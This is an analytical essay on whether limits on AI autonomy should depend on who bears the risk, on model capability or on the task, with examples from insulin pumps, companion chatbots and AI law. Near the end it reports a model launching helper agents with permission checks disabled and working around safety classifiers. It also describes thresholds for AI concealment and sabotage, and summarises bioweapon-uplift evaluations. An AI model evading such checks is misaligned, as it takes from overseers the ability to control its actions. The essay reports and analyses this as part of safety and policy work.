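# Restricting AI autonomy by the vulnerability of the people affected

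## Three things a limit on AI autonomy can attach to

Artificial intelligence systems now drive taxis, dose insulin and carry on conversations that last for months, often without a person approving each step. Governments and companies limit how far such systems may act alone. Some of those limits depend on who bears the risk, so a system is allowed to do less on its own for a child, or for a patient with a particular illness, than for other people. These limits raise the question of whether the same system should be allowed to act alone for one person but not for another.

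Some limits on AI autonomy already depend on who the user is. The insulin-pump maker MiniMed (2026) says its newest automated pump is cleared in the US for people aged seven and up with type 1 diabetes, but only eighteen and up with type 2. The pump and its dosing algorithm are the same for both groups, so whether a ten-year-old is covered depends on the diagnosis. Other rules apply to all users and depend on how powerful the system is or what job it is doing.

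### What autonomy consists of

Engineers were grading machines by how much they do alone long before chatbots existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use today. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a more recent scheme for AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, and it grades agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. At each higher level the user does less, first working alongside the agent, then only advising it, then only approving its riskier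 steps, and finally only observing.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple calculating program that runs all day in the background has a lot of autonomy even though it can do almost nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most attempts to evaluate autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs but not how much user involvement it needs.

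Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts, starts actions or keeps going without a person approving or watching each step. A system can have a lot of autonomy in one of these respects and little in another.

A robotaxi changes lanes and turns left without anyone's approval. When the software meets something it cannot resolve, such as a construction zone, it sends a request to a remote worker, who supplies "advice which the system can decide to use or reject", as the driverless-taxi company Waymo put it in a letter quoted by Futurism. The car initiates less on its own, since a passenger orders the trip and the software chooses only the moves within it. Most trips also run unwatched. Waymo put its remote staff at about 70 on duty at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 vehicles, too few to watch most trips even with a good part of the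 fleet parked.

An automated insulin system joins a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. Most such systems adjust the dose about every five minutes, using a forecast that typically looks 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. All of them add correction doses, day or night, without anyone's approval. But nearly every current system needs the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal, and one asks only for a rough description of the meal. Specialists call this arrangement a hybrid closed loop. *Fully closed-loop systems* explains that the definition of "fully closed" is still disputed. PMLive describes a newer controller, cleared in the United States in December 2025, that corrects for meals the user never announced, though glucose control may be worse than with announced meals.

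Chatbots' autonomy has changed most in their ability to start conversations. An ordinary chatbot writes only when the user has written first. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reports that Meta has tried out chatbots that send follow-up messages based on past conversations, partly to bring users back. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that, under Meta's stated limits, a bot would send such messages only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had asked at least five questions, and would stop if the first message got no answer.

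OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, go further. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. The Dot starts this task itself but waits for approval before placing the order. A Dot also keeps working across the user's other apps after the chat window closes. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December, and that the purchasing feature Plus users in the US received still needs the user's consent.

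A system's design does not fully determine its autonomy, because users loosen the controls themselves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis that found experienced users of a widely used coding agent shifted towards approving its actions automatically, though they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong.

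### Person, capability and task

A trigger is the fact that brings a legal limit into force. For limits on AI autonomy, the trigger is usually a fact about the person at risk, the system's capability, or the task.

A person trigger might be an age, a diagnosis, a pregnancy or a state of distress. These are all supposed to involve vulnerability, meaning a lasting or temporary reduction in the ability to notice, refuse, withstand or recover from a harm. Definitions differ, and the differences change who counts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity to a specific risk, so even a robust person can score high through exposure alone. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) attributes vulnerability to dependence on a more powerful party and rejects the idea that it is an inherent deficit. *Situating Vulnerability*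 (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. Some vulnerability is part of being human, as illness is; some comes from circumstances such as bereavement or poverty; and some comes from measures meant to help, as when a chatbot built to relieve loneliness displaces a user's friends. On this view, an adult who is hard to mislead can still form attachments easily, and a person's vulnerability can change within months.

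A capability trigger does not depend on any of that. It is usually a capability threshold, a level of measured ability or of computing power used in training above which extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act has a trigger of this kind. *It's complicated* (2025) explains that the Act separates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" from those that do not. A task trigger depends on what the system is doing at the time, such as driving on a public road, ranking job applicants or offering therapy.

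The three kinds of limit have different effects when different people use the same system. Suppose a chatbot remembers earlier conversations and messages users first. On Thursday it tells a user that they seemed low on Tuesday and asks how they are now. Such a product is plausible, since New York already defines an "AI companion" partly by its memory of past sessions and its unprompted questions about emotions, in the wording that ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* reproduces. Suppose three people receive the Thursday message: a 13-year-old, a healthy adult, and an adult in a mental health crisis.

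If the limit applies to people under 18, it covers the 13-year-old. Neither adult is covered once the operator has established their age, so the one in crisis gets the same message as the healthy one. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) works roughly this way. The governor signed it on 28 October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

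A person trigger can also be a condition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws on companion chatbots, all of which require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and point the user to help. A limit with this trigger applies to the adult in crisis only if he writes something that reveals the crisis, and the same is true of the teenager.

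A capability trigger treats all three people alike. If the model behind the chatbot is above the threshold, the extra duties protect everyone who uses it, including the healthy adult; otherwise they protect nobody. A chatbot also doesn't need a powerful model to have memory or send the first message. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, places memory, persona and permissions in the software around the model.

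A limit can instead attach to a task, such as a rule that no chatbot may give mental health counselling unless a clinician approves. This rule covers the healthy adult who talks through his panic attacks. It also covers the adult in crisis, but only while the conversation is counselling. If she asks the chatbot to plan a train journey, the limit no longer applies, even though her condition is the same. The rule doesn't cover the 13-year-old who wants help with fractions. Who is covered depends largely on how the drafters describe the task, because a limit on "keeping someone company" would cover all three from the first message.

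| Trigger for the limit | 13-year-old | Healthy adult | Adult in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: under 18 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Person: expresses suicidal thoughts | Only if she expresses them | Not covered | Covered once he or she expresses them |
| Capability: model above a threshold | Covered if the model is above it | Covered if the model is above it | Covered if the model is above it |
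| Task: mental health counselling | Only during counselling | Only during counselling | Only during counselling |

Real rules often combine triggers. Tobey and colleagues point out that Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This rule depends on both the user's age and the chatbot's capabilities, although it considers only whether the chatbot could do particular things, not how powerful it is overall.

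### Users, subjects and bystanders

All three people in the example are users. An affected person is anyone who bears the risk of a system's actions, and many of them never use the system.

Some of the people affected are subjects of a decision. When a welfare office uses software to score claims, the caseworker is the user and the claimant is the subject. Often the claimant is also captive, meaning that he cannot realistically refuse the system or leave it. A definition of autonomy based on the user leaves out the subject. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so an agent that consulted its user at every step could count as barely autonomous even if the person whose income is at stake had no say. The user and the subject can also belong to the same family. A parent who operates a four-year-old's insulin app is the user, and the child who receives the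 dose is the subject.

Others are bystanders, who neither asked for the system nor are the object of its decision. A robotaxi company can refuse a child a ride, because a ride requires an account and the account can record the rider's age. A child who crosses the road in front of the car has no account, so the only way to protect her is to limit where, when or how the car drives, by keeping it off certain streets, taking it out of service when schools close for the day, or lowering its speed. Each of these limits protects an adult on the same crossing just as much. A regulator could require the software to slow the car whenever its sensors detect a small pedestrian. That would be a kind of person trigger, but it would still work by limiting how the car drives, and it would depend on the car classifying the child correctly.

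Bystanders also have less access to any human supervision. Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident that showed the limits of this arrangement when members of the public urgently need someone to intervene.

### The forms a limit can take

Once a trigger applies, the required change may be exclusion, the involvement of an adult or clinician, the removal of features, protective defaults, or a demand for evidence about the group in question.

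The bluntest limit is exclusion, which means that the group is barred from using the system or that the system is not authorised for them. MiniMed's pump, for example, is not authorised for children with type 2 diabetes.

Requiring an adult or clinician to be involved lets vulnerable people use the system while restoring a human check. ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears MiniMed Go Smart MDI App* reports that in January 2026 US regulators cleared an app that supports people who inject insulin, for patients aged seven and over and for children aged two to six under adult supervision. How much this supervision protects a child depends on whether the adult reads each recommendation before acting on it or is merely in the house.

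Removing a feature takes away one part of an AI's autonomy and leaves the rest. For example, a chatbot that may not write first can't start a conversation. New York's law places a similar restriction on asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. It also bars the use of personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* gives some reason to target features. In the accounts it analyses, quick responses, memory and a configurable persona had their effect together, so improving individual replies would not be enough. Some users in these accounts became distressed after changes to a companion's memory or availability, which suggests that taking a feature from someone already attached is riskier than never supplying it. People chose to post these stories, so they cannot show how common either experience is.

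Protective defaults turn on automatically and stay on until someone with the right to turn them off does so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT" with protections that apply automatically when the company believes a user is under 18. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that, under these protections, the chatbot should not call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI has said that it will treat the user as under 18 when their age is unclear. An adult mistaken for a teenager can lift the protections by proving their age, but for a 13-year-old, who can't lift them, the default amounts to a removal of features. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the protections and any link to a parent's account end at 18, though the user can then turn on a filter for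 sensitive content or add a trusted contact.

A limit can instead attach to evidence, requiring the manufacturer to show how the system performs in a group before that group gets it. Permission can then widen step by step. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one company's insulin-dosing software for people with type 1 diabetes from the age of two, and later extended the clearance to adults with type 2. Pregnancy was a further step. The first automated system available in the United States to pregnant women with type 1 diabetes had been tested in a trial in pregnancy. Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system* presents the results as clear support, but also reports that stays of more than a day in neonatal intensive care were modestly more common in the group using the system. Until such a trial exists, patients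 outside the clearance are in much the same position as patients excluded by a rule, except that a manufacturer can end the wait by running a study.

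## The case for setting limits by who bears the risk

Most people would hesitate to leave a child, or someone with dementia, alone with a machine that acts by itself. That reaction contains several separate claims, and some are stronger than others. Written out, the argument for person triggers runs roughly like this:

- The same error does more harm to someone who is less able to notice it, refuse it, withstand it or recover from it.
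- Whoever imposes a risk owes more to the people who depend on them.
- People who are vulnerable in this way often cannot give valid consent to the risk.
- The law can identify these people well enough to write a rule about them.
- So limits on what a system may do alone should attach to them.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that restricting the system helps these people more than the alternatives would. Much of the disagreement is about that premise.

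### One error, two people

Suppose an AI agent pays bills and moves money between its user's accounts. The harm a user can expect from it in a month is roughly:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody corrects it in time × severity if nobody does

Suppose two people use the same agent. A woman of forty who reads her bank statement every week catches nine in ten of the agent's errors, while a man of eighty with early dementia catches four in ten. A lost payment also hurts him more, because he lives on savings he can't rebuild. These numbers are invented.

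| Invented example | Chance of an error in a month | Chance that nobody corrects it | Severity | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first version | 1 in 100 | 10% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Man, first version | 1 in 100 | 60% | 500 | 3.0 |
| Woman, improved version | 1 in 500 | 10% | 200 | 0.04 |
| Man, improved version | 1 in 500 | 60% | 500 | 0.6 |

The man's expected harm is fifteen times the woman's in both versions. If the agent errs equally often for both, the error rate cancels out, so making the agent more reliable reduces the expected harm to each of them but doesn't change the ratio. The man's expected harm with the improved agent is still three times what the woman's was with the first one. Errors would have to become more than fifteen times rarer for his expected harm to fall below that level.

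A better agent can leave him worse off, because people hand more important jobs to software that works well. If the improved agent also manages his investments, and an uncorrected error now does him 3,000 units of harm, his expected harm rises to 3.6 units a month, even though the agent makes a fifth as many mistakes.

A system's autonomy matters mostly because it affects the chance that an error goes uncorrected. If an agent waits for approval, somebody has an opportunity to stop it. But approval does little to protect a vulnerable user if he is the one giving it, so a useful check has to come from another person. Asking the user first therefore protects some users much less than others, which is a reason to set different limits for different people.

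The general claim about harm follows almost directly from the definition of vulnerability, but it is an open question whether a category such as "over eighty" picks out people whose numbers resemble the man's. A retired accountant of eighty-five may catch more errors than the woman does. In *Vulnerability*, a handbook chapter on law and criminology, Ranchordas and Beck give the opposite case of young people with strong digital skills who temporarily lose the ability to manage complex digital tools after a traumatic event.

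### From harm to duty

Knowing that an AI system's expected harm is greater for some people than for others is not enough to decide what to do about it. Peanuts are far more dangerous to some people than to others, and shops still sell them. Anyone arguing for limits based on who bears the risk must also explain why the maker or operator of an AI system owes something extra to the people the system could hurt most.

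In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that special duties to family, clients or patients come from the other person's vulnerability. The usual explanation is that people take on these duties by choice, through promises or contracts. Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, published the same year, developed his argument into a general theory of responsibility. Its central principle is that we must protect the interests of those who are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices. Under this theory, a party owes more to those whose interests it can affect more.

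In Goodin's sense, a person is always vulnerable to somebody and with respect to something, so "children are vulnerable" is incomplete. A 13-year-old who confides in a companion chatbot every night is vulnerable to the company that runs it, with respect to her attachment to the chatbot. But she may be no more vulnerable than an adult when the same chatbot plans her train journey.

The principle also identifies who has to act. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin's book, uses the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The responsibility to resuscitate him falls more heavily on a doctor or a trained flight attendant than on a philosopher who has never learned how. On this reasoning, a company that can switch off unprompted messages for every 13-year-old has a heavier duty than a neighbour who knows that one of them is lonely. The company's duty doesn't cancel the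 parents' duty.

Goodin holds that how a vulnerability arose makes no difference, which is an important weakness when his account is applied to AI products. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who objected that this history often determines whether a duty is fair and what response it calls for. For example, two firms might have users who have become dependent on a chatbot. One firm designed its chatbot to encourage attachment, and the other sells a homework helper that a few lonely pupils began to treat as a friend. Goodin's principle gives both firms the same duty if they are equally able to help. Kittay's objection allows a stricter duty for the firm that produced the dependence. *Feeling safe*, an ethical analysis of ketamine and esketamine treatment, likewise gives decisive moral weight to a dependency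 that the treatment creates.

Philosophers also disagree about whether vulnerability itself creates duties. In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) find it more plausible that vulnerability only alerts us to duties with some other basis, such as need or the avoidance of harm. The answer affects how rigid a limit should be. If vulnerability is only a signal, a limit should give way when the signal is wrong, as it would be for the retired accountant. If vulnerability is the source of the duty, there is somewhat more reason to keep a protection even for a person who has avoided harm so far.

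Neither view is enough to justify a restriction, because a duty to protect someone can also be met with better design, a human to call, compensation, or a slower and more closely watched version of the product. Rogers and colleagues add that Goodin's emphasis on protection leaves too little room for a person's ability to run her own life, and so risks paternalism. They want protection to support that ability wherever possible.

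### When agreement does not count

An adult who understands a risky product and uses it anyway takes on some of the responsibility for what happens. If a person cannot understand the product, or cannot realistically refuse it, the responsibility stays with whoever supplied it.

Research ethics has used this idea for decades. The Belmont Report of 1979, a US commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects, made informed consent a central protection. It also singled out groups such as the very sick, the poor and people in institutions, partly because their capacity to consent might be limited. Rogers and colleagues say the Belmont Report recommended excluding vulnerable people from research.

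AI agents complicate consent because they keep acting after the user has agreed. The man with dementia may have understood the payment agent when he installed it, but two years later it is still moving his money and he may no longer know what it does. A 13-year-old has a different problem, because she can understand the words on the consent screen without knowing what it is like to depend on a chatbot for company.

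Still, the argument from consent has limits. A parent can often agree on a child's behalf, which is a reason to require supervision rather than exclude the child. Membership of a group is also poor evidence that a particular person can't decide. *Shared decision making in mental health* notes that people grouped together as vulnerable because of mental illness may have quite different vulnerabilities, or none. Nor does valid consent make a bad product safe. Rogers and colleagues point out that a focus on consent in research does not protect participants from a dangerous protocol or an investigator with a conflict of interest. Similarly, adults who knowingly accept a chatbot designed to keep them talking need protection beyond a better consent form.

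### Layers instead of labels

The claim that the law can identify vulnerable people well enough depends partly on whether age checks and diagnoses work. It also depends on how the law defines vulnerability, and the bioethicist Florencia Luna thinks that lists of vulnerable groups define it wrongly.

In an interview for Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), Luna explained that being a woman does not make anyone vulnerable. A woman who lives where the law prevents her from ending an unwanted pregnancy acquires a layer of vulnerability. As *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* summarises Luna's example, if she is also poor and cannot read, she has more layers than a wealthy, educated woman in the same country. People gain and lose layers as their circumstances change.

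Luna's method for dealing with layers of vulnerability starts with identifying them. The second step is to look for what she calls stimulus conditions, the events that turn a disposition to be harmed into actual harm. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, health workers were educated but had a layer of vulnerability to infection, and a lack of protective equipment was the stimulus condition. The next steps are to check whether a layer tends to produce others, which she calls a cascade, and then to rank the layers by how harmful they are and how likely the harm is. These steps lead to duties to avoid making a layer worse, to remove or at least reduce it, and to help people protect themselves.

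The method describes the adult in crisis who receives a chatbot's unprompted message in more detail than any label would. Bereavement might be one layer and living alone another. The message could be a stimulus condition if it arrives at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake. If the adult then relies on the chatbot and sees less of his friends, his loneliness deepens and the layers begin to cascade. A company could stop night-time messages or encourage him to call someone without classing him as a vulnerable person.

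Luna's ranking resembles the expected-harm calculation, since both combine probability with severity. But her approach is hard to write into legislation. She distrusts fixed taxonomies and wants people to think through each situation, whereas a company has to know in advance whom a rule covers. That makes lists of groups appealing, but they have drawbacks. In *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, a study in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, researchers tried to map vulnerability with local informants and often ended up with such lists. They came to see that the lists could miss people and did not describe the layers of vulnerability or what protected people from them.

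A rule could target a layer directly, for example by forbidding unprompted messages to any user who has told the chatbot about a recent death. Chatbots with long memories make this more feasible than it used to be, but the company would have to watch for such disclosures and act on them, which many grieving people would dislike. A rule based on age would be much cruder but also much less intrusive.

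### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act turns parts of this argument into law. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
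3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU's ban applies only if there is a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the changed behaviour and the harm, whether or not the company intended any of it. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards a child for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, though BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* quotes an official who stressed that the Commission's guidance is not legally binding.

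Article 5(1)(b) incorporates the claims about harm and consent fairly directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but only where they appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this impairment because, according to the European Commission, vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might. The Commission also judges harm to them more strictly. It says that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children, and it recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

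The categories are narrower than everyday ideas of vulnerability. "Age" covers everyone under 18 and older people, whose cognitive capacity may have declined. Disability means long-term impairment. A specific social or economic situation can be extreme poverty, or something temporary such as over-indebtedness or unemployment. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. If the unprompted chatbot message seriously harmed all three recipients, the 13-year-old would belong to a protected group and the healthy adult would not. The adult in crisis would belong to one only if the crisis was part of a long-term impairment or came with a qualifying social or economic situation. Otherwise, he would be protected only if the chatbot was shown to have used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

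*Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by Oxford University Press, lists other people whom the ban's wording leaves out, including employees, gamblers, victims of gender-based violence and patients without disabilities. The essay contrasts the ban with Article 7, which guides the Commission when it updates the list of high-risk systems. Article 7 treats vulnerability as a person's position in relation to whoever deploys the system, which can result from an imbalance of power or knowledge. This is much closer to Luna's account. The essay suggests that the two provisions differ because a prohibition has to be clear and foreseeable, while instructions to a regulator can be looser.

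However, the ban adopts this argument only in part. It does not bar children from any system or set a separate level of autonomy for them. The people affected must belong to a protected group for the ban to apply, but that is far from enough. A tutoring program that helps children learn is lawful, and the European Commission also treats an engaging, humanlike companion as outside the ban if it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A company can often comply by changing the product for everyone. The article therefore supports the view that vulnerability should affect how the law judges a system's conduct, which is a weaker claim than that vulnerability should determine who may use the system.

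Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, argues that Article 5(1) was not written with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes closer to a limit on design. It would require providers of companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh doubts that a provider can easily test for this, since the harm may emerge only over time.

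### Childhood lasts longer than a model's lead

Supporters of person triggers also argue that they are more durable than triggers based on a model's capability. The most capable model may be unremarkable a few months later, so a rule about leading models applies to different products each time a company releases a better one. A rule protecting people under 18 would continue to cover the same age group as models change.

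The stability of categories such as "under 18" is a good argument for using them in legislation, because legislators will not have to revise the wording when the next model appears. It is a much weaker argument about risk, because only the category is stable. Individual children grow up, an adult's crisis may be over in weeks, and the danger that a given system poses to any of them changes whenever the system does.

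Suppose a regulator will accept an expected harm of up to 0.25 units a month from the invented payment agent. The woman is below that ceiling from the start. The man is above it with both the first version, at 3.0, and the improved one, at 0.6. He falls below it once errors become rarer than about 1 in 1,200. A limit that referred only to his diagnosis would still apply, because his dementia has not improved and may well have worsened a little, even though the original reason for restricting the agent has gone.

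A more reliable agent doesn't always reduce his risk, because people check reliable software less often. If his family stopped looking at his account after a year without mistakes, the chance that nobody corrects an error might rise from 60% to 90%, and the improved agent's expected harm would go from 0.6 back up to 0.9. A regulator would have to measure the system as his household uses it.

Regulators have a lasting reason to test a system separately for children and people with dementia, but the results may change as the system does. A limit triggered by who is affected, combined with a duty to repeat the assessment at each major release, would keep most of the benefit of a durable rule, but the law would again depend on how good the system is.

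### Stigma

A rule that singles out a group also publicly labels it. Rogers and colleagues warn that calling whole populations vulnerable can encourage people to see them as unable to look after themselves, and that others then use this view to justify controlling them. Their example is the Northern Territory Emergency Response, a 2007 Australian federal intervention that followed an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. In their view, the intervention was ostensibly meant to protect vulnerable communities but treated vulnerability as limited competence and created new vulnerabilities.

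Labelling a group vulnerable can also limit the evidence available about it. According to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*, the default way to protect a stigmatised population classed as vulnerable is frequently to exclude it from research. As a result, according to Rogers and colleagues, doctors have had inadequate information when treating children, pregnant women, older people and people with mental illnesses. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If developers respond to a ban by never testing their systems with children, nobody learns how often the systems fail them, and the lack of evidence becomes a reason to keep the ban.

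This objection is stronger against some person triggers than others. Everyone has been a child, and everyone under 18 will leave the category on a known date, so an age limit carries little lasting shame. But a psychiatric diagnosis can stay with someone for life. Requiring people to disclose one before using a payment agent would harm them, and would probably lead many to hide it. For conditions like these, protective defaults for everyone, or limits based on what a user is doing, seem better than a register of vulnerable users.

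### Restriction, supervision or evidence

The other objection is that a ban doesn't follow even if every premise is true. Expected harm has to be weighed against benefit, and the people most exposed to a system's mistakes may also have the most to gain from it. Suppose that without the agent, the man with dementia would suffer 4 units of harm a month from forgotten bills, and that the agent prevents all of this. The first version, unsupervised, causes him 3 units of harm. If his daughter approves each payment and misses only one error in ten, the harm falls to 0.5. With these invented numbers, a ban is the worst of the three choices, even though his expected harm from the unsupervised agent is fifteen times the woman's.

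If he instead loses only 0.3 units a month to forgotten bills, perhaps because most of them are already on direct debit, he is better off without the agent, supervised or not. The premises about harm, duty and consent are the same in both cases. They establish that he needs separate consideration, but what he should get depends on what he would lose.

Supervision protects him only if his daughter reads what she approves, and sometimes the supervisor is the one putting the person at risk. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that people with cognitive disabilities are exposed to abuse by their carers because they need care. A rule that gives a relative control of the agent depends on that relative being attentive and honest.

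Requiring the kind of evidence that insulin-pump makers must already provide relies less on relatives. It also fits Luna's approach, which treats vulnerability as layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of excluding psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, says that people can acquire and lose these layers one at a time. On that view, an investigator has reason to find out whether a particular patient can consent before excluding the whole ward. For the payment agent, the equivalent would be to test it with people who have early dementia, with and without a family member checking, before deciding that the diagnosis disqualifies them.

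The argument for an outright ban is strongest when an error would be irreversible, no suitable supervisor is available, and the person would lose little by going without the system. An AI toy that dares a four-year-old to climb the bookshelves meets all three conditions once the parents have left the room. An insulin pump for the same child fails the third, because she would still need insulin without it.

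## The case for setting limits by what the system can do

The toy and the insulin pump each put a particular child at risk, and someone could have identified that child beforehand. But if an AI system helps someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, the people who suffer may never have used it, and nobody can list them in advance. Supporters of capability triggers think harms like these most need special rules, and that the rules should depend on how powerful the system is.

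### Victims nobody can name

A person trigger needs a person to check, such as a 13-year-old with a chatbot account. Suppose a 25-year-old man uses the same chatbot to design a virus. The epidemic might well kill more people over eighty than anyone else. Their vulnerability increases the expected harm, but barring them from the chatbot wouldn't save any of them. To protect them, the chatbot has to refuse to help the man.

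People can easily give such victims too little weight. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl they have read about, but care little about a hospital budget cut that will cause a few more deaths among strangers. A legislature that waits for a victim to come forward will probably act late on harms of this kind.

Developers can also test for capability before release. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the release and judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results can be checked. The test was not fully independent, since METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. Still, capability can be tested in the weeks before release, whereas a child's dependence on a companion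 chatbot may take months to develop and would not show up in such a test.

Finally, one rule can cover many products. The same model might run a tutoring program, a companion and a payment agent. If the developer builds a safeguard into the service other companies use to access the model, it covers all three, as well as future products that use the service. An age limit requires each of those companies to find out how old its users are. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then run the model without the safeguard.

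### Computing power as a trigger

The simplest stand-in for capability is the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

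California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law also sets up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

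These are mostly disclosure duties, and they don't directly make any system less autonomous. The statute's definition of an AI model, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describes such systems as varying in their "level of autonomy", but the compute threshold doesn't depend on it. A model that only answers questions and one that works alone for days fall on the same side of the threshold if their training used the same amount of computing power.

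A compute threshold is easy to apply, because the developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But it tracks danger less well, because the same ability takes less computing power as training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold improvement in efficiency to illustrate what a year of progress might look like. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. A legislature would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same abilities.

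### From a test score to a safeguard

Developers' own safety frameworks are meant to measure dangerous abilities more directly. Anthropic has a voluntary policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own frameworks. One of Anthropic's thresholds is explicitly about autonomy. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal what they are doing well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Under the policy, developers should respond with measures such as code review, monitoring and restrictions on what the system may do inside the company.

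Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, gives a reason for concern that applies whoever the user is. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the company found the model launching helper agents with permission checks disabled or working around safety classifiers. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, but requiring an agent to ask for approval is a weak limit if the agent can find a way around the requirement.

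CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, shows how a test result leads to a restriction. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Safety training makes a model refuse many of the test questions, so Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier version without that training. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long exercises about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, where experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even the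 "low concern" threshold, and Anthropic doubts that this test predicts success in a real laboratory well.

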